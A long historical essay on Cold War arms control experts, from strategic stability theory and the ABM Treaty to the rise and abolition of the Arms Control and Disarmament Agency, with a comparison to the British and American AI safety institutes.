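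The new field reached a wider public through a special issue of the journal *Daedalus* in the fall of 1960. Adler reports that an enlarged edition was published as a book early in 1961 and sold out its printing of 20,000 copies, which was unheard of for such a specialised work. Schelling and Morton Halperin, a young political scientist, published *Strategy and Arms Control* the same year. They used the term "arms control" to cover any military cooperation between potential enemies that would make war less likely, limit its scope and violence, or limit the cost of preparing for it. A country could practise arms control without signing an agreement, for example by buying a different missile.

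### Strategic stability

The theory's central idea was strategic stability, a condition in which neither side would gain by striking first, even in a crisis.

Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in the open, ten at each of ten bases. One missile can destroy a whole base, but three in ten fail or miss. If the first country fires two missiles at each of the second's bases, it uses 20 and has 80 left. Each base has a 9% chance of surviving (0.3 × 0.3), so the second country keeps nine missiles on average.

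Now suppose that every missile sits in its own concrete silo, far from the others, and that a warhead has only a 30% chance of destroying one. The attacker can fire all 100 and expect to destroy 30.

| | In the open, ten to a base | In separate silos |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles the attacker fires | 20 | 100 |
| Missiles the victim has left, on average | 9 | 70 |
| Missiles the attacker has left | 80 | 0 |

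With missiles in the open, a government that wants peace may still decide to attack. Suppose it measures harm by the number of enemy missiles left to hit its cities after a first strike. It faces nine if it strikes first and 80 if it waits and the other side strikes. Waiting is worse once the chance of an enemy attack exceeds 9/80, or about 11%. Both governments can make this calculation, and each knows the other can, so either may attack out of fear that the other will. With missiles in silos, a first strike leaves the attacker with none and the victim with 70, so neither side has a reason to rush into an attack.

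City defences increase the incentive to strike first. A system that can stop 20 missiles hardly matters against an intact force of 100, because 80 still get through. But it would usually stop all the missiles that survived a surprise attack, so the country that struck first might escape unharmed. The arms controllers concluded that each side should protect its missiles, leave its cities undefended and avoid threatening the other side's missiles.

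Most senior officers found this very strange. To them, according to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Adler quotes, the theory seemed to imply that the United States should not aim at Soviet forces or defend American cities even if it could. The calculations also assume that governments compare outcomes coolly and know roughly how well the weapons work.

### Posts under Kennedy and the hotline

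John F. Kennedy's election in 1960 brought members of the community into senior government posts. Wiesner became science adviser and chairman of PSAC. McGeorge Bundy, a Harvard dean, became national security adviser and brought in Kaysen. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara recruited several RAND analysts. Schelling refused a Pentagon job on arms control and recommended John McNaughton, a Harvard law professor. When McNaughton protested that he knew nothing about the subject, Schelling offered to teach him. In 1961 Congress created an arms control agency. Its director was William Foster, who had led the American delegation to the Surprise Attack Conference.

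Two of the new officials, Wiesner and Kaysen, thought a few hundred of the new silo-based Minuteman missiles would be enough to deter an attack, but the administration settled on 1,000. According to the historian Desmond Ball, pressure from the air force and Congress strongly influenced the number. The theory had more effect on where the missiles were based than on how many there were, but it wasn't the only reason for the basing, because Eisenhower had already ordered both silos and missile submarines.

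The origin of the hotline between Washington and Moscow is easier to trace. Schelling was an early supporter of a direct link for use in a crisis, and in 1961 a government committee he chaired on war by accident or miscalculation recommended one. Gerard Smith had also proposed something similar at the State Department, and Jess Gorkin, the editor of the Sunday magazine *Parade*, had campaigned for it in print. Some diplomats and officers objected, and the idea made little progress.

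During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. On June 20, 1963, the two governments signed an agreement to set up a hotline. They chose a teleprinter link over a telephone because written messages are harder to misunderstand. The hotline followed Adler's stages, in that experts had the proposal ready and a crisis made governments take it up. But so many people had thought of the idea that the two governments would probably have built a hotline without Schelling. It was also cheap and didn't require either side to give up weapons, so nobody had much reason to oppose it.

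### The test ban and its scientific opponents

A test ban threatened the work of the weapons laboratories, and scientists fought over it for five years. At technical talks in Geneva in the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet experts agreed that a network of about 170 land stations could police a ban. Within months, new data from American underground tests suggested that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Then Albert Latter, a RAND physicist who worked with Teller, calculated that a country could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a huge underground cavity, reducing the signal by a factor of up to 300. Digging such a cavity in secret would have been very difficult, but the calculation was sound enough that supporters of the ban couldn't dismiss it, and Soviet negotiators suspected a trick.

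The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed on August 5, 1963, avoided this problem by leaving underground tests legal. In the Senate hearings that month, Teller said the treaty would stop the United States from learning how its missile defences would perform amid nuclear explosions. John Foster, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, also opposed it. Norris Bradbury, who ran Los Alamos, supported it, as did two former directors of Livermore, Herbert York and Harold Brown.

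Senators heard bomb designers of equal standing contradict one another. The designers disagreed partly about physics, but much of their disagreement was about how far to trust the Soviet Union and whether better weapons would make America safer. The political scientist Robert Gilpin had argued in a book the year before that scientists' technical advice on the ban followed their political assumptions. After the hearings, scientists could less easily claim that the science supported a treaty. Teller and his allies formed a rival expert network, and they kept their credentials and their supporters in Congress.

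The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on September 24. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had made their support conditional on a vigorous programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories and readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere, and Kennedy agreed. The treaty ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public. It did little to slow the development of weapons, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

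### Missile defence comes to the suburbs

The army had wanted to build missile defences since the 1950s. *Stopping Sentinel*, a chapter in Primack and von Hippel's book, credits scientific advisers and others inside the executive branch with blocking the first two systems, Nike-Zeus and Nike-X. In 1964 Wiesner and York, by then both out of office, argued in *Scientific American* that more weapons were making both countries less secure and that no technical solution existed. Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, called the article "an example of dirty pool", because the two men had used their standing as insiders against the policies of a government they had served.

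That November the Soviet Union paraded its own system, which the West called Galosh, and pressure on President Johnson grew. In January 1967 he and McNamara invited the past and present White House science advisers and Pentagon research directors to a meeting. York recalled that they were asked whether a defence against a Soviet attack would work and whether the country should build one, and that they answered no to both. McNamara agreed. He had come to believe that each side built weapons in response to the other's, which he called an "action-reaction phenomenon".

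Eight months later McNamara announced Sentinel, a lighter system meant to stop a small Chinese attack. The Joint Chiefs and leading senators wanted a defence, and the Republicans were preparing to make an issue of it in the 1968 election. Johnson's advisers had excellent access and were nearly unanimous on the main question, but they only succeeded in making the system smaller.

Members of the public then began to oppose Sentinel for their own reasons. Adler's notes describe plans for fifteen sites in the continental United States and one each in Alaska and Hawaii. The interceptors carried nuclear warheads, and the army wanted many of them close to cities. In Seattle, a researcher named Mack compared the announced locations with population data. *Stopping Sentinel* reports that by early summer 1968 he could tell his congressman, Brock Adams, that at least seven of the first ten sites were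 very near population centres. Adams put Mack's report into the *Congressional Record* along with studies by several of Mack's colleagues at the University of Washington. Scientists near Chicago and Boston also helped residents organise, and many of the people who filled school halls to protest simply did not want hydrogen bombs near their homes.

Nixon suspended Sentinel soon after taking office. In March 1969 he replaced it with Safeguard, which would mainly defend Minuteman silos, far from the suburbs. This removed the local protesters' complaint and weakened the arms controllers' theoretical objection, because defending missiles makes a first strike less attractive. The scientists therefore had to argue that Safeguard would defend the silos badly. It relied on a few large radars that an enemy could destroy, and it reused components from Sentinel, which was built to protect cities.

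They made these arguments at Senate hearings that spring, the first at which so many former presidential advisers openly opposed a major weapon. David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, named the Stanford physicist Wolfgang Panofsky as an outside scientist he had consulted. Panofsky then told the senators that the two had only talked informally after meeting by chance at an airport. Michael Brenner, a political scientist whom Adler quotes, thought the expert witnesses had carefully separated questions that science could answer from those that needed political judgement.

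Herman Kahn, a former RAND strategist who supported Safeguard, complained that about 90% of the scientists who usually spoke on defence in public were against it. Wohlstetter, another supporter, calculated that only 5% of the Minuteman force might survive a future Soviet attack without the system, while George Rathjens of MIT put it at about 25%. A committee of the Operations Research Society of America reviewed the dispute in 1971 and found serious mistakes in the opponents' analysis, though it took no position on whether to build the system. The critics had been right that the radars were weak, but too confident that the missiles would survive.

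On August 6, 1969, the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to cut off money for Safeguard. Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie by voting against it.

### The treaty of 1972

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on May 26, 1972. It banned nationwide defences and allowed each country two sites with no more than 100 interceptors each. A later agreement cut the limit to one site. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2. The United States finished a single Safeguard site, in North Dakota, and closed it within months.

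People still disagree about what the lost vote contributed. Nixon and Kissinger, by then his national security adviser, maintained that the Soviet Union agreed to limits because Congress had let Safeguard go ahead, which gave them something to trade. *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025*, Peace Magazine's obituary of the physicist, says instead that public opposition to nuclear interceptors in the suburbs forced Nixon to negotiate. Both can be partly true. Nixon would have had less to offer without a system under construction, but he could also see from the evenly split Senate that he would struggle to get money for a larger one.

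Adler argues that the Americans' ideas reached the Soviet Union gradually. RAND analysts found in the early 1960s that Soviet planners had no interest in technical arms control. Signs of change appeared after the Cuban crisis, and several Soviet articles in 1964 and 1965 discussed revising military doctrine. Doty's study group with Soviet scientists, which grew out of Pugwash, met for ten years from 1965. But Adler also lists other reasons for signing: American technology was ahead, the Soviet Union wanted recognition as an equal, and its leaders hoped to move money into the civilian economy. These reasons explain why the Soviet Union wanted some kind of agreement, but they explain less well why it chose to limit defences, which Kosygin had called harmless five years earlier.

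The same arms controllers failed to stop missiles with multiple warheads, which the United States began to deploy in 1970. The obituary in Peace Magazine attributes these weapons to fear of Soviet missile defences, since several warheads are harder to stop than one. The new missiles also made silos less effective, because one missile could now threaten several silos. The ABM Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002, long enough to count as a lasting institution at the highest level of influence.

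### Wilson's challenge

For decades people who knew these scientists described them as a restraint on the arms race. Garwin and von Hippel (2005) called Bethe a "citizen-advocate seeking to stem the arms race" in their tribute to him, *In Memoriam*. Killian recalled in his memoirs that Eisenhower, near the end of his life, asked after "my scientists" and said they were among the few people in Washington who had come to help the country and not themselves.

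Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, argues nearly the opposite in *Strange Stability* (2025), whose last chapter is also titled "My Scientists". He argues that these advisers ended up serving the military-industrial complex, the alliance of armed forces and weapons companies that Eisenhower warned about in 1961. Wilson calls them "R&D elites". They advised the government and spoke for arms control in public while many of them also worked for weapons contractors. In Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were*, he says that they always argued for more research and development.

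Wilson argues that strategists wanted to protect their retaliatory weapons before anyone spoke of strategic stability, so the theory cannot have led them to that policy. He says they borrowed their vocabulary from other fields. In an extract from the book, he traces "deterrence" to nineteenth-century criminology and says it entered the nuclear debate in 1951 through Senator McMahon, who had headed criminal prosecutions at the Justice Department. An earlier article, listed on his Harvard University page, traces Schelling's idea of stability to Keynesian economics. Wilson thinks experts applied the concept inconsistently, to justify policies they preferred for other reasons.

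This part of his case is only moderately damaging. A borrowed metaphor can still describe something real, and the arithmetic about missiles in the open works whatever it is called. His point about inconsistency is stronger. In the 1969 debate, for example, opponents of city defences had to find new reasons to oppose a defence of missiles.

Wilson's second charge concerns money and secrecy. Officials can't have been surprised that advisers had industrial ties, since two of PSAC's first members, James Fisk and William Baker, were executives at Bell Laboratories, which developed the Nike missile defences. But newspaper readers and senators often didn't know who else paid the scientists they were listening to. Matias (2026), a researcher who studies technology and society, responds to Wilson's book in *Strange Stability*. The response describes what Wilson calls the doctrine of "development without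 deployment", under which scientists could oppose building a weapon and still ask for money to go on studying it.

In the most disputed case, Bethe and Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, published an article against missile defences in *Scientific American* in March 1968. They explained how cheap decoys and the effects of nuclear explosions on radar could defeat a system like Sentinel. According to Matias's retelling of Wilson's account, the two had submitted a draft in favour of a light defence and the magazine's editors steered them into opposing it. Wilson made this argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in January 2026, and the Bulletin later published a reply by von Hippel defending Bethe's and Garwin's integrity.

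Bernstein (2026), in *Responsibility in scholarship*, went through Wilson's evidence document by document. Barton Bernstein is a historian of nuclear weapons, and some of his objections are serious:

- Wilson wrote that PSAC saw "valid arguments" for Nike-Zeus in 1960, but the committee had said that there "may be" such arguments.
- Wilson quoted a PSAC panel's support for more missile defence research in 1965 but left out its warning that deployment might be to the country's "long-term net disadvantage".
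- In July 1969 Garwin told every senator in a letter that he had contributed to the concepts behind Safeguard, so he was not hiding that work.
- Garwin seems to have had no outside defence contracts after about 1952.

Bernstein also criticizes Wilson for suggesting that the two physicists calculated how to oppose the Pentagon while remaining insiders, after admitting that it is hard to say why they accepted the magazine's changes. The question is hard to settle because the government has closed Bethe's papers to researchers on national-security grounds. Bernstein has asked Wilson to put his copies of them online.

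These objections weaken the claim that Garwin deceived the public. They are less effective in defending Bethe. Bernstein does not deny that Bethe did paid work for defence contractors, but asks why Wilson assumes that it shaped his opinions. The objections hardly affect the milder argument Wilson gave the Harvard Gazette, that the scientists served these interests "sometimes without realizing they were doing it". Co-optation usually works this way, but it is very hard to test for, because sincere advice and unconsciously self-serving advice can look exactly the same.

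Other early responses to the book were warmer. The Publishers Weekly review *Strange Stability* (2025) praised it as a "sharp puncturing of Cold War mythology" and stressed the advisers' financial incentives. In an endorsement for Wilson's book, the nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein agreed that the defence complex had effectively co-opted the advisers. But a trade review and a publisher's endorsement are not independent checks of the archives. Bernstein's examination of the documents is the closest so far, though it covers only one episode.

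The ABM Treaty offers a better test of Wilson's thesis than the motives of two physicists. Development without deployment describes much of the treaty well. It limited what each country could build, while allowing laboratory research and the testing and improvement of defences at fixed sites on land. But it also banned developing and testing defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Scientists who mainly wanted to protect research would hardly have welcomed that ban. Contractors also stood to earn far more from building Sentinel, which was estimated to cost $5 billion, than from studying it.

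Wilson and Adler agree that a small group of experts taught the government to think in terms of stability. Adler asks how the group's ideas got into a treaty. Most of Wilson's evidence doesn't contradict his answer, because an adviser paid by a contractor can still persuade a president. Wilson asks which ideas the group kept out, and his strongest evidence is on disarmament. Arms controllers argued that nobody could verify it and that, in a world without nuclear weapons, the first country to rearm would have an overwhelming advantage. The second argument uses the same logic as the worked example, since a few hidden bombs matter enormously when the other side has none. Wilson points out that it was also very convenient for the laboratories and companies that employed the people who made it. By 1969 Schelling was telling Congress that the talk of "general and complete disarmament" at the start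 of the decade had been "fantasy and pretense".

Wilson suspects that some of the most influential R&D elites now come from Silicon Valley, but he calls this a hunch. The arrangements he found in the archives were hidden from the public at the time, and he thinks it may take a future historian to uncover today's equivalents.

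## The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1961–1999

The arms controllers who joined the Kennedy administration could expect to leave after a later election. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which Congress created in 1961, was more likely to last, so it is a good test of Haas's claim that institutions preserve experts' influence. Adler's account of the arms controllers' success ends with the ABM Treaty of May 1972. Within a year the White House was cutting the agency's budget by a third, and in 1999 the government abolished it.

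### The 1961 Act

In his 1960 campaign, Kennedy complained that the government had fewer than a hundred people studying nuclear disarmament, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *25 years in arms control's bureaucratic trenches* (1986). Eisenhower had first assigned disarmament to a White House adviser, who quarrelled with the secretary of state, and later to a small unit inside the State Department. John McCloy, the Republican elder statesman who oversaw the drafting of Kennedy's bill to create the agency, told the Senate that arms control was too important to be "buried in the State Department".

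Thomas Graham, who spent much of his career at the agency, explained the reasoning to senators in his testimony, *A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process* (Graham, 2008). He said that the State Department exists to maintain good relations with other countries, and that an official who presses Pakistan about nuclear weapons, or accuses Russia of violating a treaty, damages those relations. The bureau responsible for that country often objects and usually wins.

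The U.S. *Arms Control and Disarmament Act* (1961) gave the agency four tasks: research, preparing and managing negotiations, public information, and running any inspection systems that future treaties might require. The agency's director became the principal adviser on arms control to both the president and the secretary of state. But the Act put him "under the direction of the Secretary of State", so he reported to the official he was most likely to disagree with.

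Dean Rust worked at the agency for about 25 years. In an interview published by ADST, an association that collects diplomats' oral histories, he said that directors seldom went to the president against the secretary of state's wishes. But they had their own seat when the National Security Council discussed arms control, he said, and the secretary could not stop an issue from reaching the president.

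Congress was wary of the new agency. The Act ruled out any disarmament except by treaty or further legislation, and it required a security investigation of every employee and contractor. Robert Lovett, a former defense secretary, warned that the agency might become "a sort of bureau of beatniks". Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst who worked there under President Carter, says in his short memoir *ACDA* that Kennedy's administration chose Republicans to reassure people with such worries. The first two directors, William Foster and Gerard Smith, were Republicans who had held high office, and Lovett joined the agency's advisory committee.

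The agency was tiny. Luther Carter (1973), in *The Arms Control Agency*, a news report for *Science*, put its staff at no more than 270 and its budget at no more than $10 million a year. Defence spending was then above $80 billion, at least 8,000 times as much. The agency relied on the far larger State Department for administrative services.

### Treaties, research and training

The agency's first success was the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Goodby, who was on the staff, describes its part in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*. Most of the State Department's supporters of a test ban had moved to the new agency, where a team of scientists joined them. In the summer of 1962 they drafted two treaties, a total ban and a limited one that allowed underground tests. Hardly anyone expected the Soviet Union to accept a limited ban, which it had rejected for years, and Foster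 was at first more interested in a total ban. The agency planned to keep pressing for a total ban with inspections and to offer the limited treaty if the Soviet government refused inspectors. The two governments eventually agreed on the limited treaty.

Goodby thinks that without the agency Kennedy would probably have left the key decisions to a second term, because the other departments all had reasons to delay. Secretary of State Dean Rusk, for instance, put more effort into a declaration against spreading nuclear weapons. But Goodby says the treaty also depended on Kennedy's personal interest and on pressure from Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister. The agency's clearest contribution was to have a draft treaty ready when the Cuban Missile Crisis made Khrushchev more willing to sign.

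The evidence is stronger for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The State Department was promoting a NATO nuclear fleet that would have included West Germany, and it opposed a treaty that might interfere. Graham says the agency argued for the treaty almost alone inside the government and then led the American side in the negotiations. Goodby gives Rusk more credit and traces the treaty to Rusk's interest in the subject. Still, the president took the agency's side after it had argued against the State Department for years, so the agency probably changed a decision, which is the third level of influence.

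Much of the agency's other work attracted little notice. Its lawyers drafted treaties and warned other departments when their plans might breach one. It also paid for research, which mattered because the Pentagon had a stake in the results. Luther Carter reports that a Pentagon research agency had tried to obscure advances in telling underground explosions from earthquakes. Stephen Ledogar, an ambassador to the disarmament talks in Geneva, recalled that ACDA paid for and looked after the American delegation, a job no other department wanted.

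The agency also trained people. In a comment on Krepon's memoir, the nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn calls it an "incubator of talent" where many American arms control experts began their careers. Bunn is not a neutral witness, since his father, George Bunn, had drafted the 1961 Act, but Krepon agreed that he had underrated this part of the agency's record. Beyond the specialist training that a university could also provide, the agency gave its staff experience of negotiating with the Soviet Union and arguing with the Pentagon, which they took to other posts.

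### Dependence on the president

Krepon writes that the agency "never felt independent" when he worked there. It needed the State Department's support and the president's guidance to have any effect, because the Pentagon and the Energy Department could overwhelm it. The political scientist Duncan Clarke examined its role and effectiveness in *Politics of Arms Control* (1979).

The agency's legal powers mattered less than the president's habits. Under Nixon, officials settled their positions for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in the Verification Panel, a committee chaired by Henry Kissinger on which the agency was one member among several. Gerard Smith was ACDA's director and the chief negotiator, and by statute he had "primary responsibility" for arms control. But Kissinger bargained with the Soviet government through a private channel without telling Smith, and shut him out of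 the last stage of talks that he had led for more than two years.

### The purge of 1973

The SALT I agreements of 1972 consisted of the ABM Treaty and a five-year freeze on offensive missiles. The freeze allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based missiles and the United States 1,054, with a similar gap for missiles on submarines. The United States had more warheads and better guidance, neither of which the freeze limited, but the unequal missile totals looked bad. Senator Henry Jackson of Washington, a Democrat who favoured high defence spending, attacked the disparity.

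General Edward Rowny recalled, in an oral history from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, that Kissinger let Senator Jackson name the military's representative at the next round of talks in return for his support for the ABM Treaty. Jackson chose Rowny. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to pick his own man and swore that Jackson would make the choice "over my dead body", but by Rowny's account he gave in the next day. The Pentagon's official history, *SALT II*, confirms that Nixon gave Jackson this unusual privilege.

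After Nixon's re-election in November 1972, the White House demanded resignations from ACDA's senior officials and from all 15 members of its advisory committee, including McCloy and Foster. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the agency lost a fifth of its employees. A career diplomat with no experience in nuclear matters took over the SALT delegation. ACDA's budget fell from $10 million to $6.6 million in a year when Nixon wanted to raise military spending by $4.2 billion. Nixon's press secretary, Ron Ziegler, described what remained as "a research and staffing agency", but money for outside research had fallen by 75%.

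Jackson's responsibility is harder to establish than the purge itself. He said openly that the agency had a selfish interest in reaching agreements and should not run negotiations, and the White House consulted him before choosing its next director, Fred Iklé. Graham says the cuts came "in the wake of" Jackson's criticism, while the Monitor attributes them to Nixon's belief that arms controllers were disloyal. Foster, who knew Washington well, told *Science* that he could not find out who was behind them. Jackson clearly influenced the appointments, but these accounts do not show that he asked for the budget cut, and Nixon had enough reason to make it without Jackson's urging.

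The agency recovered because the law had preserved it and its posts, but a hostile president could fill those posts with people who disagreed with its founders. Graham credits Iklé, a strategist from RAND, with rebuilding it within a few years. But Iklé was sceptical of arms control, and had just published an article attacking the "dogma" that only the threat of mass killing could deter an attack. According to Krepon, the analysts who arrived at this time began a split in the staff between strong supporters of strategic arms control and its opponents. In January 1978 the Federation of American Scientists was still complaining that President Carter had replaced few of the people who came in after "the intense purge of doves".

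### Warnke, Rostow and Adelman

Carter nominated Paul Warnke, a Washington lawyer, both to direct the agency and to lead the SALT II talks. Hard-liners attacked him, and the veteran negotiator Paul Nitze called his views "screwball". In March 1977, TIME reported, the Senate confirmed him as director by 70 votes to 29, but as negotiator by only 58 to 40. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, or 67 votes if everyone is present. Warnke's opponents had therefore shown, before he negotiated anything, that they could probably block a treaty.

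Warnke resigned in October 1978. Krepon says Warnke did not want to distract from the coming debate over SALT II, which an organised group of former officials was already campaigning to defeat. Two more directors followed him before Carter left office.

President Reagan's first director, Eugene Rostow, had been a leading critic of SALT II, but the administration forced him out in January 1983 after what a senior State Department official called "a long series of difficulties". Democrats attacked his successor, Kenneth Adelman, as an opponent of arms control. According to Krepon, when Pentagon officials wanted to stop agreements that State Department officials wanted to make in the early Reagan years, the agency usually sided with the Pentagon officials. Gerard Smith told the Monitor in 1986 that the agency's influence had been "nil, maybe negative", and that "heretics" now ran it. Adelman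 answered that arms agreements did not guarantee peace and that Reagan had got the Soviet Union to discuss real reductions.

Events partly supported Adelman. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of missiles, and the START treaty of 1991 made deep cuts in long-range weapons. The agency took part in both negotiations but did not lead the policy. The Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1992), which Krepon wrote with two colleagues, found that the most influential arms control advisers under Reagan and George H. W. Bush were in the State Department. The largest reductions of the Cold War came when ACDA was weak, because a president and a secretary of state who wanted agreements could get them without it. Its defenders had to argue from periods like the 1960s, when the State Department had other goals.

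### The bargain with Helms

By 1992 the agency had lost most of its ambassadors to the State Department, and experienced staff were leaving. But the Stimson Center's report credited it with keeping the Chemical Weapons Convention alive and doubted that the treaty would otherwise have been close to signing. In 1993 the State Department proposed to absorb the agency. The Pentagon and the Energy Department, its old opponents, argued for keeping it, and it survived. Graham adds that it was at first the only part of the government that supported extending the moratorium on nuclear tests, which President Clinton extended that year.

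The 1994 elections gave Republicans control of Congress. Jesse Helms, the new chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wanted to merge the independent agencies for arms control (ACDA), foreign aid and information into the State Department. The Clinton administration resisted him in 1995, but it needed his committee to release the Chemical Weapons Convention for a vote by early 1997 so that the United States could be an original member and help shape the inspections.

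In December 1996 the White House told ACDA's director, John Holum, that the agency would have to give up its independence. Holum asked his closest advisers whether to "negotiate or fight", and they all chose to negotiate. The agency had little support in Congress, the administration or elsewhere. All four assistant directors would soon be gone, and Helms could block their replacements. The merger was one of the concessions made to secure ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for which ACDA had done more than any other agency. Clinton announced the merger in April 1997, and the Senate approved the convention the same month by 74 votes to 26.

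*Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (Tierney, 1995), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, set out the case for closing the agency. John Tierney, who had worked there from 1981 to 1993, mainly objected to the government paying an agency to recommend arms control as the preferred way to protect a country, when it was one of several. He also thought too little remained to be negotiated to justify a budget of $61.2 million. Existing treaties would take decades to carry out, but he argued that other departments could do that work. He proposed giving negotiations to the State Department, the dismantling of Soviet weapons to the Pentagon and technical questions about testing to the Energy Department, with two small bipartisan commissions to watch over verification and the spread of weapons.

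The Arms Control Association published the reply, *In Memoriam: ACDA* (Keeny, 1997). Spurgeon Keeny had been the agency's chief scientist until Nixon forced him out in 1973. He argued that a president needs to hear options that the State Department would suppress to serve some diplomatic aim, and that Kennedy had decided against putting the agency in the Pentagon because the Pentagon sought security by building arms. Keeny admitted that the agency had done well only under presidents who cared about arms control, and that under Reagan its leaders were as often opponents of arms control as supporters.

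Tierney's point about advocacy is weaker than it looks, because every department in these debates argues for its own work, and nobody expects the armed services to be neutral about weapons. His point about the workload was stronger in 1995, though the test ban treaty and the permanent extension of the NPT, both of which the agency worked on, were still to come. The NPT supports Keeny's claim about suppressed options, but he had few examples from the second half of the agency's existence.

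### What survived inside the State Department

ACDA closed at midnight on April 1, 1999, but nobody lost a job. About 200 of its staff moved to the State Department, where they joined 50 or 60 people already working on the same issues. Some of them had T-shirts printed with a sinking ocean liner and the words "She went before her time".

Holum's negotiators had tried to preserve the agency's independence on paper. A new under secretary, at first Holum himself, could attend any National Security Council meeting on arms control. He could also write to the president through the secretary of state, who could add comments but had to forward the message. A presidential directive of June 1998 recorded the right to attend. The verification experts, who judged whether other countries were cheating, kept a separate office, which Congress later insisted on making a bureau. The lawyers kept less independence,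 since they now worked under the department's legal adviser.

Rust found that he got more cooperation from the department's regional offices once he belonged to the same organisation. But his range of subjects narrowed, and if the secretary sided with a regional bureau, "the issue is then dead".

These protections lasted about as long as the officials who had negotiated them stayed in office. President George W. Bush's administration withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and merged the arms control and non-proliferation bureaus in 2005. Graham blames the reorganisation for burying arms control, though he concedes that Bush had appointed people with no commitment to it. Bush would probably have chosen an equally uncommitted director for an independent ACDA, as Reagan did. Rust preferred a separate agency, but he also thinks that an administration's policies matter more than where its experts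 work. The New START treaty of 2010 supports his view, because State Department officials negotiated it eleven years after the agency was abolished.

Graham's better argument is that the agency could recover as long as it existed in law. A new president could revive it with a few appointments and some money, as happened twice. After 1999, a president would have needed Congress to create it again.

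### The AI safety institutes

The nearest counterparts in AI are the safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced around a summit in November 2023. They too give a government its own technical staff to work on one danger. In their first year, both concentrated on evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone do things such as carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and neither had any power to regulate (Araujo, Fort and Guest, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024).

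| | ACDA | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Ministerial decision | Commerce Department decision, after a presidential order |
| Budget | $10 million before the 1973 cut; $61.2 million in 1995 | £100 million until 2030 (2024 figure) | $10 million for 2024–25 |
| Staff | Up to about 270 | Dozens of researchers in 2024 | About a dozen in 2024 |
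| Right to advise the head of government | Yes, by statute | No | No |
| Access to the technology | Secret nuclear data, with the Atomic Energy Commission's approval | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers |

ACDA's budget of $10 million in the early 1970s was worth about $70 million in 2024 dollars, seven times what the American institute received. The British institute was much better funded from the start and recruited well-known researchers.

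The largest difference between ACDA and the AI institutes is access. The American government owned the weapons that ACDA wanted to limit, so the agency had to get other officials to share information. The AI institutes study products that belong to private companies. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test major new models before and after release, but such agreements are voluntary and a company can end them. Araujo and his co-authors note the worry that closeness to the industry could make the institutes less impartial. They also report complaints that the institutes duplicate existing bodies, a complaint the State Department also made about ACDA.

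The American and British governments have already changed the legal basis, names or duties of their institutes without needing a vote. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order behind the American institute. The next month the British government renamed its own the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on crime and national security, not bias or freedom of speech. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose new duties included guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

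Both institutes were still working under their new names in late 2026. Unlike ACDA in 1973, they had kept their main task, testing models, partly because security and competition with China appealed to ministers who disliked the word "safety". Congress had created ACDA, so its supporters there could defend it, and no president or senator managed to close it for 26 years after Nixon's purge. The AI institutes have no such protection if a later minister loses interest in testing.

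## Team B and the Committee on the Present Danger

Many arms controllers lost their posts in the purge of 1973, but most officials in Washington still thought about nuclear weapons in terms of strategic stability. In 1976 a panel of outside experts known as Team B told the CIA in a secret report that Soviet leaders rejected that theory and wanted to be able to win a nuclear war. Some panel members then joined a public campaign against the SALT II treaty, and several took office under President Reagan.

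Arms controllers had made their case in *Scientific American* and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, where other physicists could check their calculations. Team B never had to win an argument in those magazines, because its evidence was secret and its main subject was what Soviet leaders wanted, on which physicists had no special authority.

### Wohlstetter and the advisory board

Every year the American intelligence agencies jointly wrote a National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet strategic forces. Most people who followed the subject remembered the "missile gap" of 1959–61, when the estimates had credited the Soviet Union with far more long-range missiles than it had. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, who had defended Safeguard five years earlier, argued that the agencies had since underestimated the number of Soviet missiles. In the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*,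 Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst and diplomat, later compared the forecasts with the actual numbers.

| Year of estimate | Forecast of Soviet long-range missile launchers | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Wohlstetter was right about these years. Even the air force, which usually gave the highest figures, predicted no more than 900 launchers when it dissented from the 1964 forecast. Garthoff writes that the 1965 forecast assumed the Soviet government wanted only "a satisfactory deterrent". In effect, the analysts assumed that Soviet planners thought like American arms controllers.

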